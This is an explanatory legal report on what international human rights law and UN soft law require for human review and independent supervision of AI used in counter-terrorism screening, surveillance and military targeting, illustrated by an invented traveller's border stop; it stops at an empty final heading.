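# Human oversight of AI in counter-terrorism surveillance and targeting: what international law requires and what a binding rule must contain

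## AI systems used in counter-terrorism and the law that applies to them

Counter-terrorism is the work that police, border agencies, intelligence services and armed forces do to prevent terrorist attacks and find the people who plan them. Much of this work involves searching for things like one name among millions of passengers or one conversation in a mass of intercepted traffic, and states increasingly use software for the first stage of that search. The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a background note for a meeting in Geneva, lists surveillance, law enforcement, biometric identification, border management, threat detection and military targeting among governments' current uses of AI.

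Most of these tools are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person formally takes. Some produce a flag, which marks a person as a possible match, suspect or risk. Others produce a target nomination, which proposes a person or object for attack. A flag or nomination of the wrong person or object is a false positive. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people try to catch such errors and deliberate misuse.

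Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 uses of AI at US Customs and Border Protection in 2025 and 51 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where the number had nearly doubled in a year. Those counts also include customs and immigration work. The overlap is normal. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, notes that states justify travel surveillance mainly by counter-terrorism and then also use it to investigate other crimes.

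### What the systems do

Passenger risk scoring starts with two records. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, advance passenger information (API) comes from the passport and the passenger name record (PNR) comes from the booking. Airlines send both to a government office, usually called a Passenger Information Unit, where software compares them with watch-lists and with rules that describe suspicious patterns. An analyst in the unit reviews the flags and decides which to pass on to a border officer, who acts on them. The UN supplies software for this called goTravel, which the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) describes in its *goTravel FAQ*.

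Not every system that flags travellers scores them. The US counterpart, the Automated Targeting System, uses rules based on officers' experience, past cases, trend analysis and raw intelligence. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), it scores cargo but not travellers, who either match a rule or do not. Some commercial products go beyond rule matching. In Lighthouse Reports' *Computer says no fly*, one vendor's chief data scientist says that how its software picks out a risky traveller "is kind of a mystery". goTravel has no AI functions at present, though UNOCT says a later version might, with human operators vetting the results. The point for a drafter is that a hand-written rule and a trained model can both lead to the same traveller being interviewed, though an analyst can at least read the rule.

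Face-matching software converts a photograph of a face, taken by a camera or phone, into a set of numbers and compares it with the images on a watch-list. It produces a probability that two images show the same person, which is why Chatham House, a London policy institute, warns of both false positives and missed matches. Before any officer looks at anyone, somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software sends an alert. Lowering the threshold means officers miss fewer wanted people but stop more of the wrong ones. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes rules on accuracy thresholds and safeguards for watch-lists. US border and immigration officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces and fingerprints with agency records. It has been in use since May 2025, according to the government inventory that FedScoop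 examined.

The public knows much less about the analysis of intercepted communications. The inputs are calls, messages and records of who contacted whom, often combined with social media posts or travel data. The output may be a ranked list of accounts or a map of contacts, and an intelligence analyst decides whether to open a file, ask for a warrant or add a name to a watch-list. Research on public posts gives an idea of the accuracy. Robinson and Suchanow (2025), in *Submission in response to the Call for Input*, cite researchers in Qatar who analysed more than three million tweets and separated supporters of the Islamic State group from its opponents with 87% accuracy.

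A tool with that accuracy would be a poor basis for searching a whole population, because the people an agency wants are very rare. Suppose an agency ran such a tool on a million accounts, of which a thousand belonged to real supporters, and the 13% error rate held for supporters and everyone else alike. The tool would find 870 of the supporters but also flag 129,870 other people, so about one flag in 150 would be right. The Qatar tool had an easier task, and an agency could tune its own to flag fewer people, though it would then miss more supporters. Even so, a reviewer in this field should expect most flags to be wrong.

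Militaries use AI to nominate targets. The system analyses surveillance imagery, intercepts and intelligence files and proposes a person, building or vehicle to attack, which an officer then approves or rejects. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* cites reporting that the Israeli military used AI to select tens of thousands of potential Hamas and Islamic Jihad targets in Gaza, and that the US operation in Venezuela in January 2026 reportedly used AI to map bombing sites in Caracas. Both governments described these operations as counter-terrorism. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *AI in conflict* (November 2026) warned of military target selection becoming an automated "factory of targets".

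### One traveller, from booking to border stop

The passenger, Nadia, and the country she flies to are invented. The steps follow UNOCT's account of goTravel, with a border stop added at the end.

1. Months before the trip, a police force asks the Passenger Information Unit to add a suspect's phone number to a watch-list. goTravel requires a justification and logs it. A supervisor could refuse the entry, and so could a judge or regulator if the law gave one that power.
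2. Nadia books a ticket and gives her phone number, which used to belong to the suspect. The airline sends her data to the unit. She or the airline could correct a mistake in the record, but only if one of them knew of it.
3. The software compares her record with the list and produces a flag. Nobody intervenes here. UNOCT says that 99% of passengers pass without any manual check, which in a country with ten million air passengers a year would still leave analysts about 100,000 records, or some 270 a day.
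4. An analyst opens the match. This is the first point at which a person looks at Nadia's case, and the analyst could dismiss it on seeing that only the number fits.
5. The analyst confirms the hit instead, and the system sends a message to the authority that asked for the alert. An officer there could query it before passing it on.
6. A border officer stops Nadia. The officer could ask two questions and let her go, or could search her phone, detain her or refuse her entry.
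7. Nadia misses her connection and never learns why. A regulator or court could later examine the log, find the outdated number and order its removal.

"Human oversight" can mean individual review or independent supervision. In individual review, a person such as an analyst or border officer examines the system's output about a particular person or target before anyone acts on it. In independent supervision, a court, regulator or commission outside the agency authorises or checks the use of the system as a whole, as when a judge must approve a watch-list or a regulator audits the system's log. A rule that uses the phrase without saying which kind it means leaves the agency to choose.

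The analyst and the regulator catch different mistakes. The analyst can notice that a phone number has changed hands, but sees one record at a time and will probably not notice that the list as a whole falls mostly on one ethnic group. A regulator with the full log can see that pattern, but only long after Nadia has missed her flight. Secrecy is another reason for outside oversight, because people cannot complain about a flag they do not know about. Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights (an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council), told the Asser Institute that people often do not know they are under surveillance, and called for regulators or ombudspersons with the power, resources and expertise to monitor these systems.

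Individual review also varies a good deal in substance. An analyst makes the decision when they have the underlying file, enough time and real freedom to dismiss the match, but only confirms the match when they just check that the number on the screen equals the number on the list. The log would show the same entry in both cases. The border officer may then treat the hit as settled because an analyst approved it, even though the analyst expected the officer to check it further.

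The current US federal test, as quoted by Nextgov, treats an AI use as "high impact" when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with legal or similarly weighty effects. An agency can argue that a tool falls outside such a test because a person reviews the output before a decision is made. Just Security found that, under an earlier scheme, the Department of Homeland Security had classed some tools as not affecting rights on the ground that a human reviewed their output, even though that output could be used in an investigation or prosecution. The article also pointed to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. A reviewer who merely confirms the output can therefore leave Nadia worse off than no reviewer would, if the reviewer's presence takes the system outside the safeguards.

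### The layers of law

The main treaty here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which binds the states that join it and protects life, liberty, privacy and fair trial. UN Security Council decisions are also binding, because UN members agreed in the Charter to carry them out. In this field, the Council has mostly ordered states to collect more data. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) lists resolutions 2178, 2396 and 2482 as the source of the duties to gather passenger data and use watch-lists. Resolution 2396 also created the first binding obligation to build biometric systems, as Privacy International's *New Report on "The Use of Biometric Data to Identify Terrorists"* points out. The Council added that states must respect human rights law in doing so, but did not specify who must check a match.

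Treaty texts are short, and other bodies interpret them. The Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, monitors the ICCPR. Courts and governments give weight to its interpretations, but these don't bind them as a judgment would. Regional courts issue binding judgments. In the European Union, a directive on passenger data already requires individual review of every positive automated match "by non-automated means", according to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that directive narrowly and ruled out self-learning AI for assessing passengers, in a passage quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

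Soft law consists of UN reports, resolutions and principles that guide states but do not bind them as treaties do. It includes reports by the Special Rapporteur and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), and the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006 and reviews every two or three years. Soft law can shape treaty interpretation and national statutes, but it depends on political agreement, which has become harder to reach. In ICCT's *A House Divided*, Saul reports that the review of 1 July 2026 was the first to go to a vote and that it only carried over the 2023 text, without any of the stronger wording on oversight and accountability that states had proposed.

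Domestic statute applies directly to Nadia's analyst. It can name the reviewer, set a time limit and attach a penalty, and no UN text does this for an individual officer. Governments also write national security exemptions into statutes, which exclude security, defence or intelligence uses from a law. Just Security cites a survey of 14 African countries in which seven had such exemptions in their data protection laws. Other states, including the UK, are still drafting legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) contains the UK government's November 2026 response to its consultation on police use of face matching.

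The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. It applies when an armed conflict exists in fact, whether between states, between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Calling an opponent a terrorist does not create an armed conflict. Human rights law continues to apply during an armed conflict. Nadia's border stop, in a country at peace, falls under human rights law alone. A strike on a nominated target in a war falls under both bodies of law, while a strike outside any armed conflict must meet the much stricter human rights standard for killing.

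### A system trained to find something states have not defined

None of these layers contains an agreed definition of terrorism. Treaties cover particular acts, such as hijacking aircraft and taking hostages, but states have not adopted the general convention that India proposed in 1996. The July 2026 resolution, which passed by 140 votes to three, again urged states to "make every effort" to conclude it, according to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*.

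Robinson and Suchanow argue that the missing definition makes discrimination more likely. A developer trains a model on past cases labelled as terrorism, and the labels come from the state's own convictions, files and watch-lists. The model then finds people who resemble those the state has called terrorists. If the state lists journalists, flagging a journalist counts as a success, even in an accuracy test, because the test uses the same labels. When states share watch-lists, the problem spreads to officers abroad who have no way of knowing how a name got on the list.

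This limits what individual review can do. An analyst who carefully checks whether Nadia is the person on the list will catch a mistaken identity. But if she was listed because of something she wrote, the analyst will confirm the match and she will be sent to the interview room. Someone with authority over the list has to catch that error, and a rule that requires only individual review does not assign anyone to do so.

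### The claim that UN frameworks stop short

Robinson and Suchanow wrote their submission in September 2025 for NSW Young Lawyers, a committee of the Law Society of New South Wales in Australia, in response to Saul's call for input. They describe the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy as a non-binding political commitment with no concrete arrangements for oversight. They argue that the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and OHCHR's 2021 recommendations on AI address transparency and accountability in general terms but "stop short of requiring meaningful oversight" of AI in counter-terrorism.

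That claim concerns only two documents. The submission concludes from it that there is an "absence of enforceable international law", although elsewhere it relies on several articles of the ICCPR, which binds its parties. The first claim could be right even if the second is wrong. The kind of oversight that is missing also matters, because a text might require independent supervision without mentioning individual review, or the reverse. The next four sections test both claims, first against the UN recommendations and the Guiding Principles, and then against the binding law on privacy, liberty, fair trial and the right to life.

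## What UN privacy and counter-terrorism recommendations ask for

In 2019, the Human Rights Council asked the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) to examine how profiling, automated decisions and machine learning affect privacy. Robinson and Suchanow were referring to OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021, A/HRC/48/31) when they wrote that OHCHR's recommendations on AI stop short of meaningful oversight.

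OHCHR addressed the report to states and companies in general, and much of it is about welfare, hiring and social media. But one part covers law enforcement, national security, criminal justice and border management. OHCHR also gives "erroneously flagging an individual as a likely terrorist" as an example of the harm faulty data can do.

### Paragraphs 45 and 24 of the 2021 report

OHCHR's most important recommendation for human oversight, in paragraph 45, is that the law should prescribe "mandatory involvement of human supervision and decision-making" where a system is likely to harm people's rights. In the same paragraph, OHCHR lists national security among the sectors that should be prioritised for regulation because the stakes for individuals are so high. It also calls for bans on uses of AI that human rights law cannot justify, and for moratoriums on technology such as live facial recognition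 until states can ensure that its use will not violate rights.

In paragraph 45, OHCHR advises that governments "should" pass a law that makes human supervision "mandatory". A government that ignores this advice does not break any obligation by doing so. Where OHCHR restates existing law, it mostly uses "must". For example, it says that interference with privacy must serve a legitimate purpose, be necessary and be proportionate, and cites decisions of the Human Rights Committee under the ICCPR. For human supervision, it cites one article in an academic law journal. Paragraph 45 is therefore good evidence of what OHCHR thinks a statute should contain, but weak evidence that the ICCPR already requires human supervision.

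The sentence is too vague to copy into a statute. "Human supervision and decision-making" might mean an analyst who decides each case or a manager who monitors the whole system, and OHCHR does not specify when the person must step in or what they must be able to see. "Likely" is also unclear. Any one of ten million air passengers is unlikely to be wrongly stopped, but a system that screens all ten million will almost certainly stop some of them wrongly. An agency that applied the test to each passenger separately could conclude that it never needed a reviewer. A binding rule could avoid this by making the requirement for human review depend on the system's effects on everyone it screens.

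Many legal systems require reasonable suspicion for a search or an arrest, which means that the officer must have facts pointing to the person being searched or arrested. OHCHR writes in paragraph 24 that AI assessments "by themselves should not be seen as a basis for reasonable suspicion", because they are only predictions of probability.

Paragraph 24 calls for evidence beyond the AI assessment, which individual review does not necessarily provide. Suppose a trained model rather than a watch-list had flagged Nadia, the invented traveller of the previous section. If an analyst looked at the model's output and agreed with it, the border officer would still be acting on the AI assessment alone, because the analyst would have added no evidence. The agency would need a separate fact, for example that she had booked her ticket together with a person already under investigation. If it got that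 fact from an automatic lookup in another database, without anyone looking at the case, it would be following paragraph 24 but not paragraph 45. A rule consistent with both paragraphs must therefore require a human decision and a fact beyond the flag.

OHCHR's reason for paragraph 24 is open to the objection that suspicion is always a matter of probability. Police act on tips from informants that often turn out to be wrong, and a flag that was right nine times out of ten would be better evidence than many tips. But the same report contains better reasons. OHCHR points out that seemingly small error rates can do far more damage when a system operates at scale. This was the problem with the search for extremist accounts described earlier, where about one flag in 150 was right. OHCHR also says that opaque models are hard to examine. A judge can ask an officer why an informant seemed reliable,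 but the officer may have no comparable answer about a model. Neither reason would apply with much force to an accurate and explainable tool, so states that have one will probably resist an absolute rule.

In paragraph 42, OHCHR suggests that legislators consider a right to object to fully automated decisions. This would not help most travellers, because an agency can argue that a decision was not fully automated if an analyst was involved at any point. OHCHR gives more attention to supervision. It says that some combination of administrative, judicial and parliamentary bodies needs to provide independent, impartial oversight of the development, deployment and use of AI, and that data privacy authorities need effective enforcement powers and adequate resources.

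### Why the formal recommendations matter

The report ends with ten recommendations for states, four for states and companies together, and four for companies. None mentions human supervision, human decision-making or a reviewer, and none repeats the point about reasonable suspicion.

On a strict reading, the omission of mandatory human decision-making from the recommendations counts against the report. Paragraph 45 mentions it between bans and moratoriums, but of the three, OHCHR carried only bans and moratoriums into the recommendations. A busy ministry will look there for what it has to answer, and a government could fairly reply that the High Commissioner had not formally recommended mandatory human decision-making to it.

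On a broader reading, the whole report is advice, and the list of recommendations at the end only summarizes it. Under recommendation 59(f), states should adopt laws that "adequately prevent and mitigate" the harms of AI, and paragraph 45 describes what those laws should contain. No part of the report is binding, so a proposal in the body on page 12 has the same legal force as one in the list on page 15. Later UN experts have relied on the body of the report as well as its recommendations.

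The broader reading better reflects what OHCHR wants, and it makes Robinson and Suchanow's claim too strong, because OHCHR did call for mandatory human decision-making in a paragraph that names national security. Their claim is right about the formal recommendations if "oversight" means individual review, but not if it means independent supervision. OHCHR recommends that independent authorities enforce data privacy law, that states and companies let external auditors examine automated systems, and that partnerships between governments and AI companies come under independent human rights oversight. No OHCHR report could meet a standard of "requiring" oversight, since the office has no power to require anything of a state.

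The criticism still has some force because the report lacks detail. OHCHR does not specify who should review a flag, how soon, with access to what information, or with what power to reject it. An agency whose analyst clicks "confirm" on 270 records a day could claim to have human decision-making, and the report provides no way to settle whether it does.

### Ní Aoláin's 2023 report

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin (2023), Saul's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, dealt with counter-terrorism directly in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, addressing states, UN bodies and companies. She repeated OHCHR's point about suspicion almost word for word and added administrative measures and "deeper, more intrusive surveillance" to the list of things that an AI assessment alone should not trigger. This matters for intelligence work, where a flag usually leads to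 closer watching and may never lead to an arrest.

Ní Aoláin recommends independent supervision in much more detail than OHCHR did, but she too leaves out the point about suspicion, and she does not ask for individual review. She wants the bodies that supervise intelligence services to have direct access to the services' operational systems, stored data and audit trails (logs of who did what), so that they can carry out random checks and unannounced inspections. She also wants supervisors to be alerted when agencies share data with foreign partners, because an agency loses control of data once it has shared them. A supervisor with these powers could find the outdated phone number that caused Nadia's stop without waiting for a complaint.

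This emphasis follows from Ní Aoláin's argument that abuse is built into counter-terrorism because states, lacking an agreed definition of terrorism, define it to suit their own interests. If she is right, an analyst who works for such a state is a weak safeguard. But her approach also has weaknesses. Inspection comes too late for a traveller whom officers have already detained, and the governments that most need an independent supervisor are the least likely to set one up.

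Ní Aoláin was also concerned about inaccurate or discriminatory algorithmic decisions based on passenger data, and called for an independent audit of the UN programme that supplies goTravel, the passenger-screening software described earlier. Three years later, staff of Privacy International and Statewatch wrote in Just Security that the programme still had no human rights oversight mechanism of its own and relied on each country's system of redress.

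The annex to her report is the closest of these texts to legislation. It contains draft commitments for a treaty on spyware, software that secretly copies the contents of a phone or computer, worded as obligations ("Each State party shall"). Companies could make or sell spyware only if it required users to select which types of data and which contacts to monitor, and kept a permanent, uneditable record of what each user did and when. Companies would have to investigate their buyers and could not sell to agencies of states outside the treaty. Likely victims could sue in the ordinary domestic courts.

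The selection requirement builds human oversight into the spyware. The software cannot take everything by default, so someone has to choose what to take, and the record shows who chose. A comparable rule for AI screening might prevent a system from sending a hit to a border post until a named analyst had opened the underlying file. Neither rule would guarantee careful review, because a user can select every category in seconds and an analyst can open a file without reading it, but a court would at least know whom to question. The annex is only a proposal, and Ní Aoláin wrote it for spyware, so a drafter can borrow its technique but cannot cite it as authority for reviewing AI flags.

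### Saul's papers on AI and facial recognition

Saul published his own position paper, *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism*, in 2025. According to the UN Human Rights Council background note, Switzerland paid for it and co-sponsored its launch in New York that October. The panel for the Geneva discussion the following March included the director of legal affairs at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

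In a passage of the paper that Just Security quotes, Saul criticised the Security Council for urging states to adopt new technologies "without paying sufficient regard to the human rights risks", including in countries with no independent judges. He also warned that AI-driven mass surveillance can lead to the suppression of activists, minorities and journalists, according to Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford research group whose evidence he cited. He saw promise in general AI laws such as the European Union's, provided that legislators avoid excessive exceptions for security, policing and borders.

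Saul was more explicit about human control in an interview with Baroni (2026), *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*. He called for specific legal frameworks and "effective human control and oversight", so that algorithms are explainable and people can complain and seek a remedy. The background note for the Geneva meeting also mentioned concerns about "the degree of human supervision and control". An agency could not tell from either phrase whether an analyst must approve each flag. Saul's call for independent regulators or ombudspersons was more specific. Like OHCHR and Ní Aoláin, he describes the outside supervisor more precisely than the analyst, perhaps because human rights bodies have long experience of designing courts and commissions and much less of designing how analysts work.

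The UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism's *Facial Recognition Technology* (19 June 2026) covers law enforcement, counter-terrorism and national security. In 2021, OHCHR wrote that biometrics urgently needed more human rights guidance. It also recommended a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places until the authorities could show that the technology was accurate, had no discriminatory effects and met privacy standards. Ní Aoláin repeated that recommendation in 2023. The recommendation is soft law, so a moratorium depends on governments choosing to observe it. The British government has instead written rules for using live facial recognition in immigration enforcement.

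### OHCHR's 2026 report on due diligence

In June 2026, OHCHR published another report on AI, A/HRC/62/33, this time on human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to human rights. The UN Human Rights Council had requested it in *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote. The report addresses states' obligations and explicitly covers national security and military uses, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

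Summaries differ on what OHCHR now recommends on human oversight in its report A/HRC/62/33. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, which describes an advance unedited version, lists "meaningful human oversight" among the recommendations. CADE's other summary lists a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and "access to human review and effective remedies". *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, from the University of Padua's Centro Diritti Umani, lists the right to contest decisions but not human review. Anyone who relies on the report for this point should quote its own wording, because the summaries' phrases are not equivalent.

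"Meaningful human oversight" could include a duty to review a flag before anyone acts on it. "Access to human review" more naturally means that a person can ask an official to reconsider a decision the agency has already made. That can work well for a refused welfare payment, where the claimant gets a letter, but it works badly for Nadia, who has already missed her flight and does not know that a system flagged her. Where secrecy prevents people from asking for review, a rule has to require it without a request.

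The main novelty of the 2026 report is its legal argument. *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca's commentary on a University of Valladolid website, explains that OHCHR treats due diligence as an existing duty of states and not only as a management tool for companies. OHCHR traces the duty to two disputes between states. The Trail Smelter arbitration concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged American land, and in the Corfu Channel case the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. In a May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described an enhanced form of due diligence, which OHCHR applies to AI, with forward-looking risk assessment, independent monitoring, transparency and access to a remedy.

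A state has this duty once it knows, or ought to know, of a risk. Researchers have documented biased outputs and automation errors for years, so a government could no longer defend a bad screening system by saying nobody had expected false positives. As García Salamanca reads the report, the government would in effect have to show that a system was safe before using it, rather than leave the people it flagged to prove harm afterwards. In law enforcement, border control and military work, a state that could not adequately assess or reduce the risks might have to give up the system. Human review is one way to reduce a risk, but appointing a reviewer would not meet this standard if the agency produced too many flags for anyone to check properly.

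This is the best answer so far to Robinson and Suchanow's statement that enforceable international law is absent, but it has weaknesses. The older cases concerned harm that one state did to another, which is very different from a border officer questioning a passenger. The climate opinion is advisory and comes from a regional court. Due diligence also normally lets the state choose its means, so a state could say it had chosen audits over individual review. García Salamanca also notes that OHCHR proposes no binding way to make states comply and ends by offering its advisory services. The argument supports a general duty to control these systems more strongly than a duty to have a person review each flag.

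### What states themselves have adopted

Resolutions of the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council also do not bind states as treaties do, but governments negotiate them, so they are better evidence of what governments will accept. The most important one on AI is General Assembly resolution 78/265, adopted without a vote in March 2024. It calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The UN Human Rights Council background note uses stronger wording, saying that states affirmed they "must refrain" from deploying such systems. Just Security describes the resolution as "calling on" states, which is closer to its legal effect.

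Resolution 78/265 also encourages many measures that include promoting human oversight, for example through the review of automated decisions. It lists human alternatives and effective redress as other options. A state that offered a complaints procedure but no review before action could therefore argue that it had followed the resolution.

The resolution applies only to AI in the non-military domain, so it does not cover target nominations. It does cover police and border systems, even when their purpose is national security, because "non-military" is a narrower exclusion than the national security exemptions in some AI laws. Systems that serve both military and non-military purposes are harder to classify. The US National Security Agency is part of the defence department, and could argue that its analysis of intercepted messages is military even when the result goes to a border officer.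 A drafter who borrows the word "non-military" should define it by what the system does, so that people's protection does not depend on where an agency sits in the government.

Resolutions on digital privacy and new technology are mostly more general. OHCHR cites General Assembly resolution 75/176, on privacy in the digital age, as recognising the need for a human rights-based approach to AI. The preamble of an earlier United Nations resolution on new technology encourages states and companies to apply the Guiding Principles. These resolutions have had more influence through the reports they commissioned. The Council's 2019 request led to the report that contains paragraph 45, and its 2025 request led to the work on due diligence.

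States have been more reluctant in the counter-terrorism setting. In the 2023 review of the UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, they called for scaling up the use of AI to keep pace with terrorists, according to a Just Security article. Ahead of the 2026 review, the article urged them to include a call to refrain from AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and to carry out due diligence before and during the use of new technology. When Baroni asked Saul which of his 17 published recommendations he would keep if he could keep only one, Saul chose stronger human rights due diligence by states, regional organisations and the UN.

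The resolution of 1 July 2026 only carried over the 2023 text, so the Strategy still calls for scaling up AI. Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026) judge in *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform?* that the review again left human rights protections weak.

The same governments had agreed to firmer language on AI in 2024, in a resolution about sustainable development that excluded the military. Ní Aoláin had warned that UN guidance on new technology would suffer if counter-terrorism bodies led the discussion, because their frame of reference is too narrow. Her warning concerned the Security Council and its committees, but the two General Assembly texts are consistent with it. States may be more willing to accept a duty of human review in an instrument on AI or privacy, but that instrument would have to cover security agencies.

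### The main texts compared

All six texts below are soft law.

| Text | Written by and for | Wording | Human oversight | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and AI report, 2021 | OHCHR, for states and companies | "Should" for human supervision; "must" mostly where it restates the ICCPR | Mandatory human decision-making in paragraph 45 but not in the recommendations; independent supervision in both | Covered, as a priority sector |
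| New technologies report, 2023 | Ní Aoláin, for states, UN bodies and companies | "Recommends"; "shall" in the draft spyware commitments | No suspicion from AI alone; detailed powers for independent supervisors | Covered |
| Position paper on AI, 2025 | Saul, mainly for states | Recommendations | "Effective human control and oversight", in Saul's words to Baroni; independent regulators or ombudspersons | Covered |
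| Due diligence report, 2026 | OHCHR, for states | Recommendations based on a duty that OHCHR treats as binding | "Access to human review", according to CADE; independent oversight bodies | Covered, including military uses |
| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | General Assembly, for states and others | "Calls upon" and "encourages" | Review of automated decisions as one example of oversight | Covered only where non-military |
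| Counter-Terrorism Strategy review, 2026 | General Assembly, for states and UN bodies | Political commitments | 2023 text carried over, without the stronger oversight wording that states had proposed | Covered |

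## What the UN Guiding Principles ask of states and suppliers

Governments buy much of their counter-terrorism technology from companies. An agency may rent cloud storage from one firm, license face-matching software from another and use both with its own watch-list, so several organisations contribute to the flag that gets a traveller stopped. The Guiding Principles are the main UN text on dividing responsibility among them. They are also the second document that, according to Robinson and Suchanow, stops short of requiring meaningful oversight.

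The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) sets out 31 principles under three pillars. Under the first, states have a duty to protect people from human rights abuse by companies and other third parties, through laws, regulation and courts. Under the second, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with any harm they are involved in. The third is access to remedy, which covers how victims can complain and have the harm put right.

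The Guiding Principles fit security AI awkwardly. The first pillar mainly addresses companies, such as mines or factories, that harm people while the state fails to restrain them. In counter-terrorism, the state is the customer, and its own officers may detain the wrong traveller. The state's duty not to do that comes from treaties such as the ICCPR, and the Guiding Principles add little to it. They are more useful for dealings between agency and vendor. The commentary to Principle 13 counts state bodies among a company's business relationships, so a vendor should examine how a police force or army uses its product.

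### Authority without new obligations

The UN Guiding Principles state in their opening pages, "Nothing in these Guiding Principles should be read as creating new international law obligations". This wording reflects the failure of an earlier set of Norms, drafted by a UN expert body, that would have placed on companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states accept in treaties. The Norms divided companies from campaigners and won little support from governments, according to *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), the report that presented the Principles to the Human Rights Council. The UN Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie to start again, and Ruggie describes the Principles as spelling out what existing standards imply and where they fall short.

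Principle 1 restates existing law. It says that states "must" protect people against abuse by companies, because human rights treaties already oblige them to. The principles on procurement, due diligence and leverage use "should" instead. Their authority comes from the UN Human Rights Council's endorsement in 2011 and from their use by governments and companies since then. For example, the Council's *Resolution on human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025) recalls that, under the Principles, technology companies should anticipate and address harm from the "end-use" of their products. This makes it hard for a vendor to argue that only the police are responsible for how they use its software.

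Companies also adopt the Principles as their own policy and write the resulting commitments into contracts, which courts can enforce. The ordinary law on complicity applies whatever status the Principles have. The commentary to Principle 17 gives the usual international standard for aiding and abetting as knowingly providing practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime. Due diligence helps a company defend itself but does not automatically clear it. The Special Rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory took the same view in a report on corporate complicity, according to Law for Palestine's *Summary of the UN Special Rapporteurs Report on Corporate Complicity* (2025).

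### The state as buyer

Principle 5 comes closest to a rule on oversight. When states contract with companies for services that may affect human rights, they should exercise "adequate oversight", and the commentary mentions independent monitoring and accountability mechanisms. A government that hired a firm to run its passenger screening would keep all its treaty obligations and need a way to check the firm's work.

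Principle 6 fits better when an agency buys the software and runs it itself. Under this weaker principle, states should "promote respect" for human rights among the companies they buy from, for instance through contract terms. Chile does this by using its standard tender documents for AI to ask suppliers for bias analyses and statistical measures of fairness.

So Robinson and Suchanow are right about individual review, which the 2011 text never mentions. They are less right about independent supervision, which Principle 5 does address, though mainly for the contractor and not for the officers who act on the contractor's output.

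Principle 7 covers conflict-affected areas, where the risk of gross abuses is highest. The states where companies are based should warn them of that risk, help them assess it, and withdraw public support from any company that is involved in gross abuses and refuses to cooperate. The commentary says this may be necessary because the state where the fighting takes place may have lost control of its territory. Military AI often presents a different problem, because the army buying the system may be firmly in control of the territory and the supplier's home government may be its ally. The commentary to Principle 2 also says that international human rights law does not generally require home states to regulate what their companies do abroad.

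### The supplier and its customer

The company's main task is human rights due diligence, which Principle 17 breaks into assessing impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the results and communicating them. Suppose a vendor is about to sell screening software to the country that Nadia, the invented traveller, is flying to. Before signing, it should estimate how many travellers the software would wrongly flag and who they would be. It could then set a stricter threshold, or require in the contract that an analyst open the file before the system alerts a border post. After launch, it should find out how many confirmed hits proved wrong and say publicly what it is doing about the errors. It should reassess the impacts when conditions change, such as when a war begins.

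Principle 18 also calls on companies to consult the people who might be affected. This is difficult when a system is secret, because neither the vendor nor the travellers know who is on the list. The commentary allows a company to consult independent experts and human rights defenders instead.

What the company should do next depends on how it is involved in the harm. The examples in this table are invented.

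| Involvement | What Principle 19 calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | A contractor runs the screening and itself refuses people boarding |
| The company contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, and use leverage to reduce what remains | A vendor sets the alert threshold so low that analysts cannot check the flags |
| The harm is directly linked to its product, without a contribution from the company | Use leverage; if that fails and cannot be increased, consider ending the relationship | An agency keeps unlawfully collected data on ordinary cloud storage |

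Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company can increase it by offering incentives or acting with others. Before ending a relationship, the company should consider whether leaving would harm people, as it might if a police force replaced an accurate face-matching tool with a worse one. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should see change or leave, though the commentary says only that it should "consider" ending the relationship. A company that stays must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

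### What the 2025 UN reports add on AI

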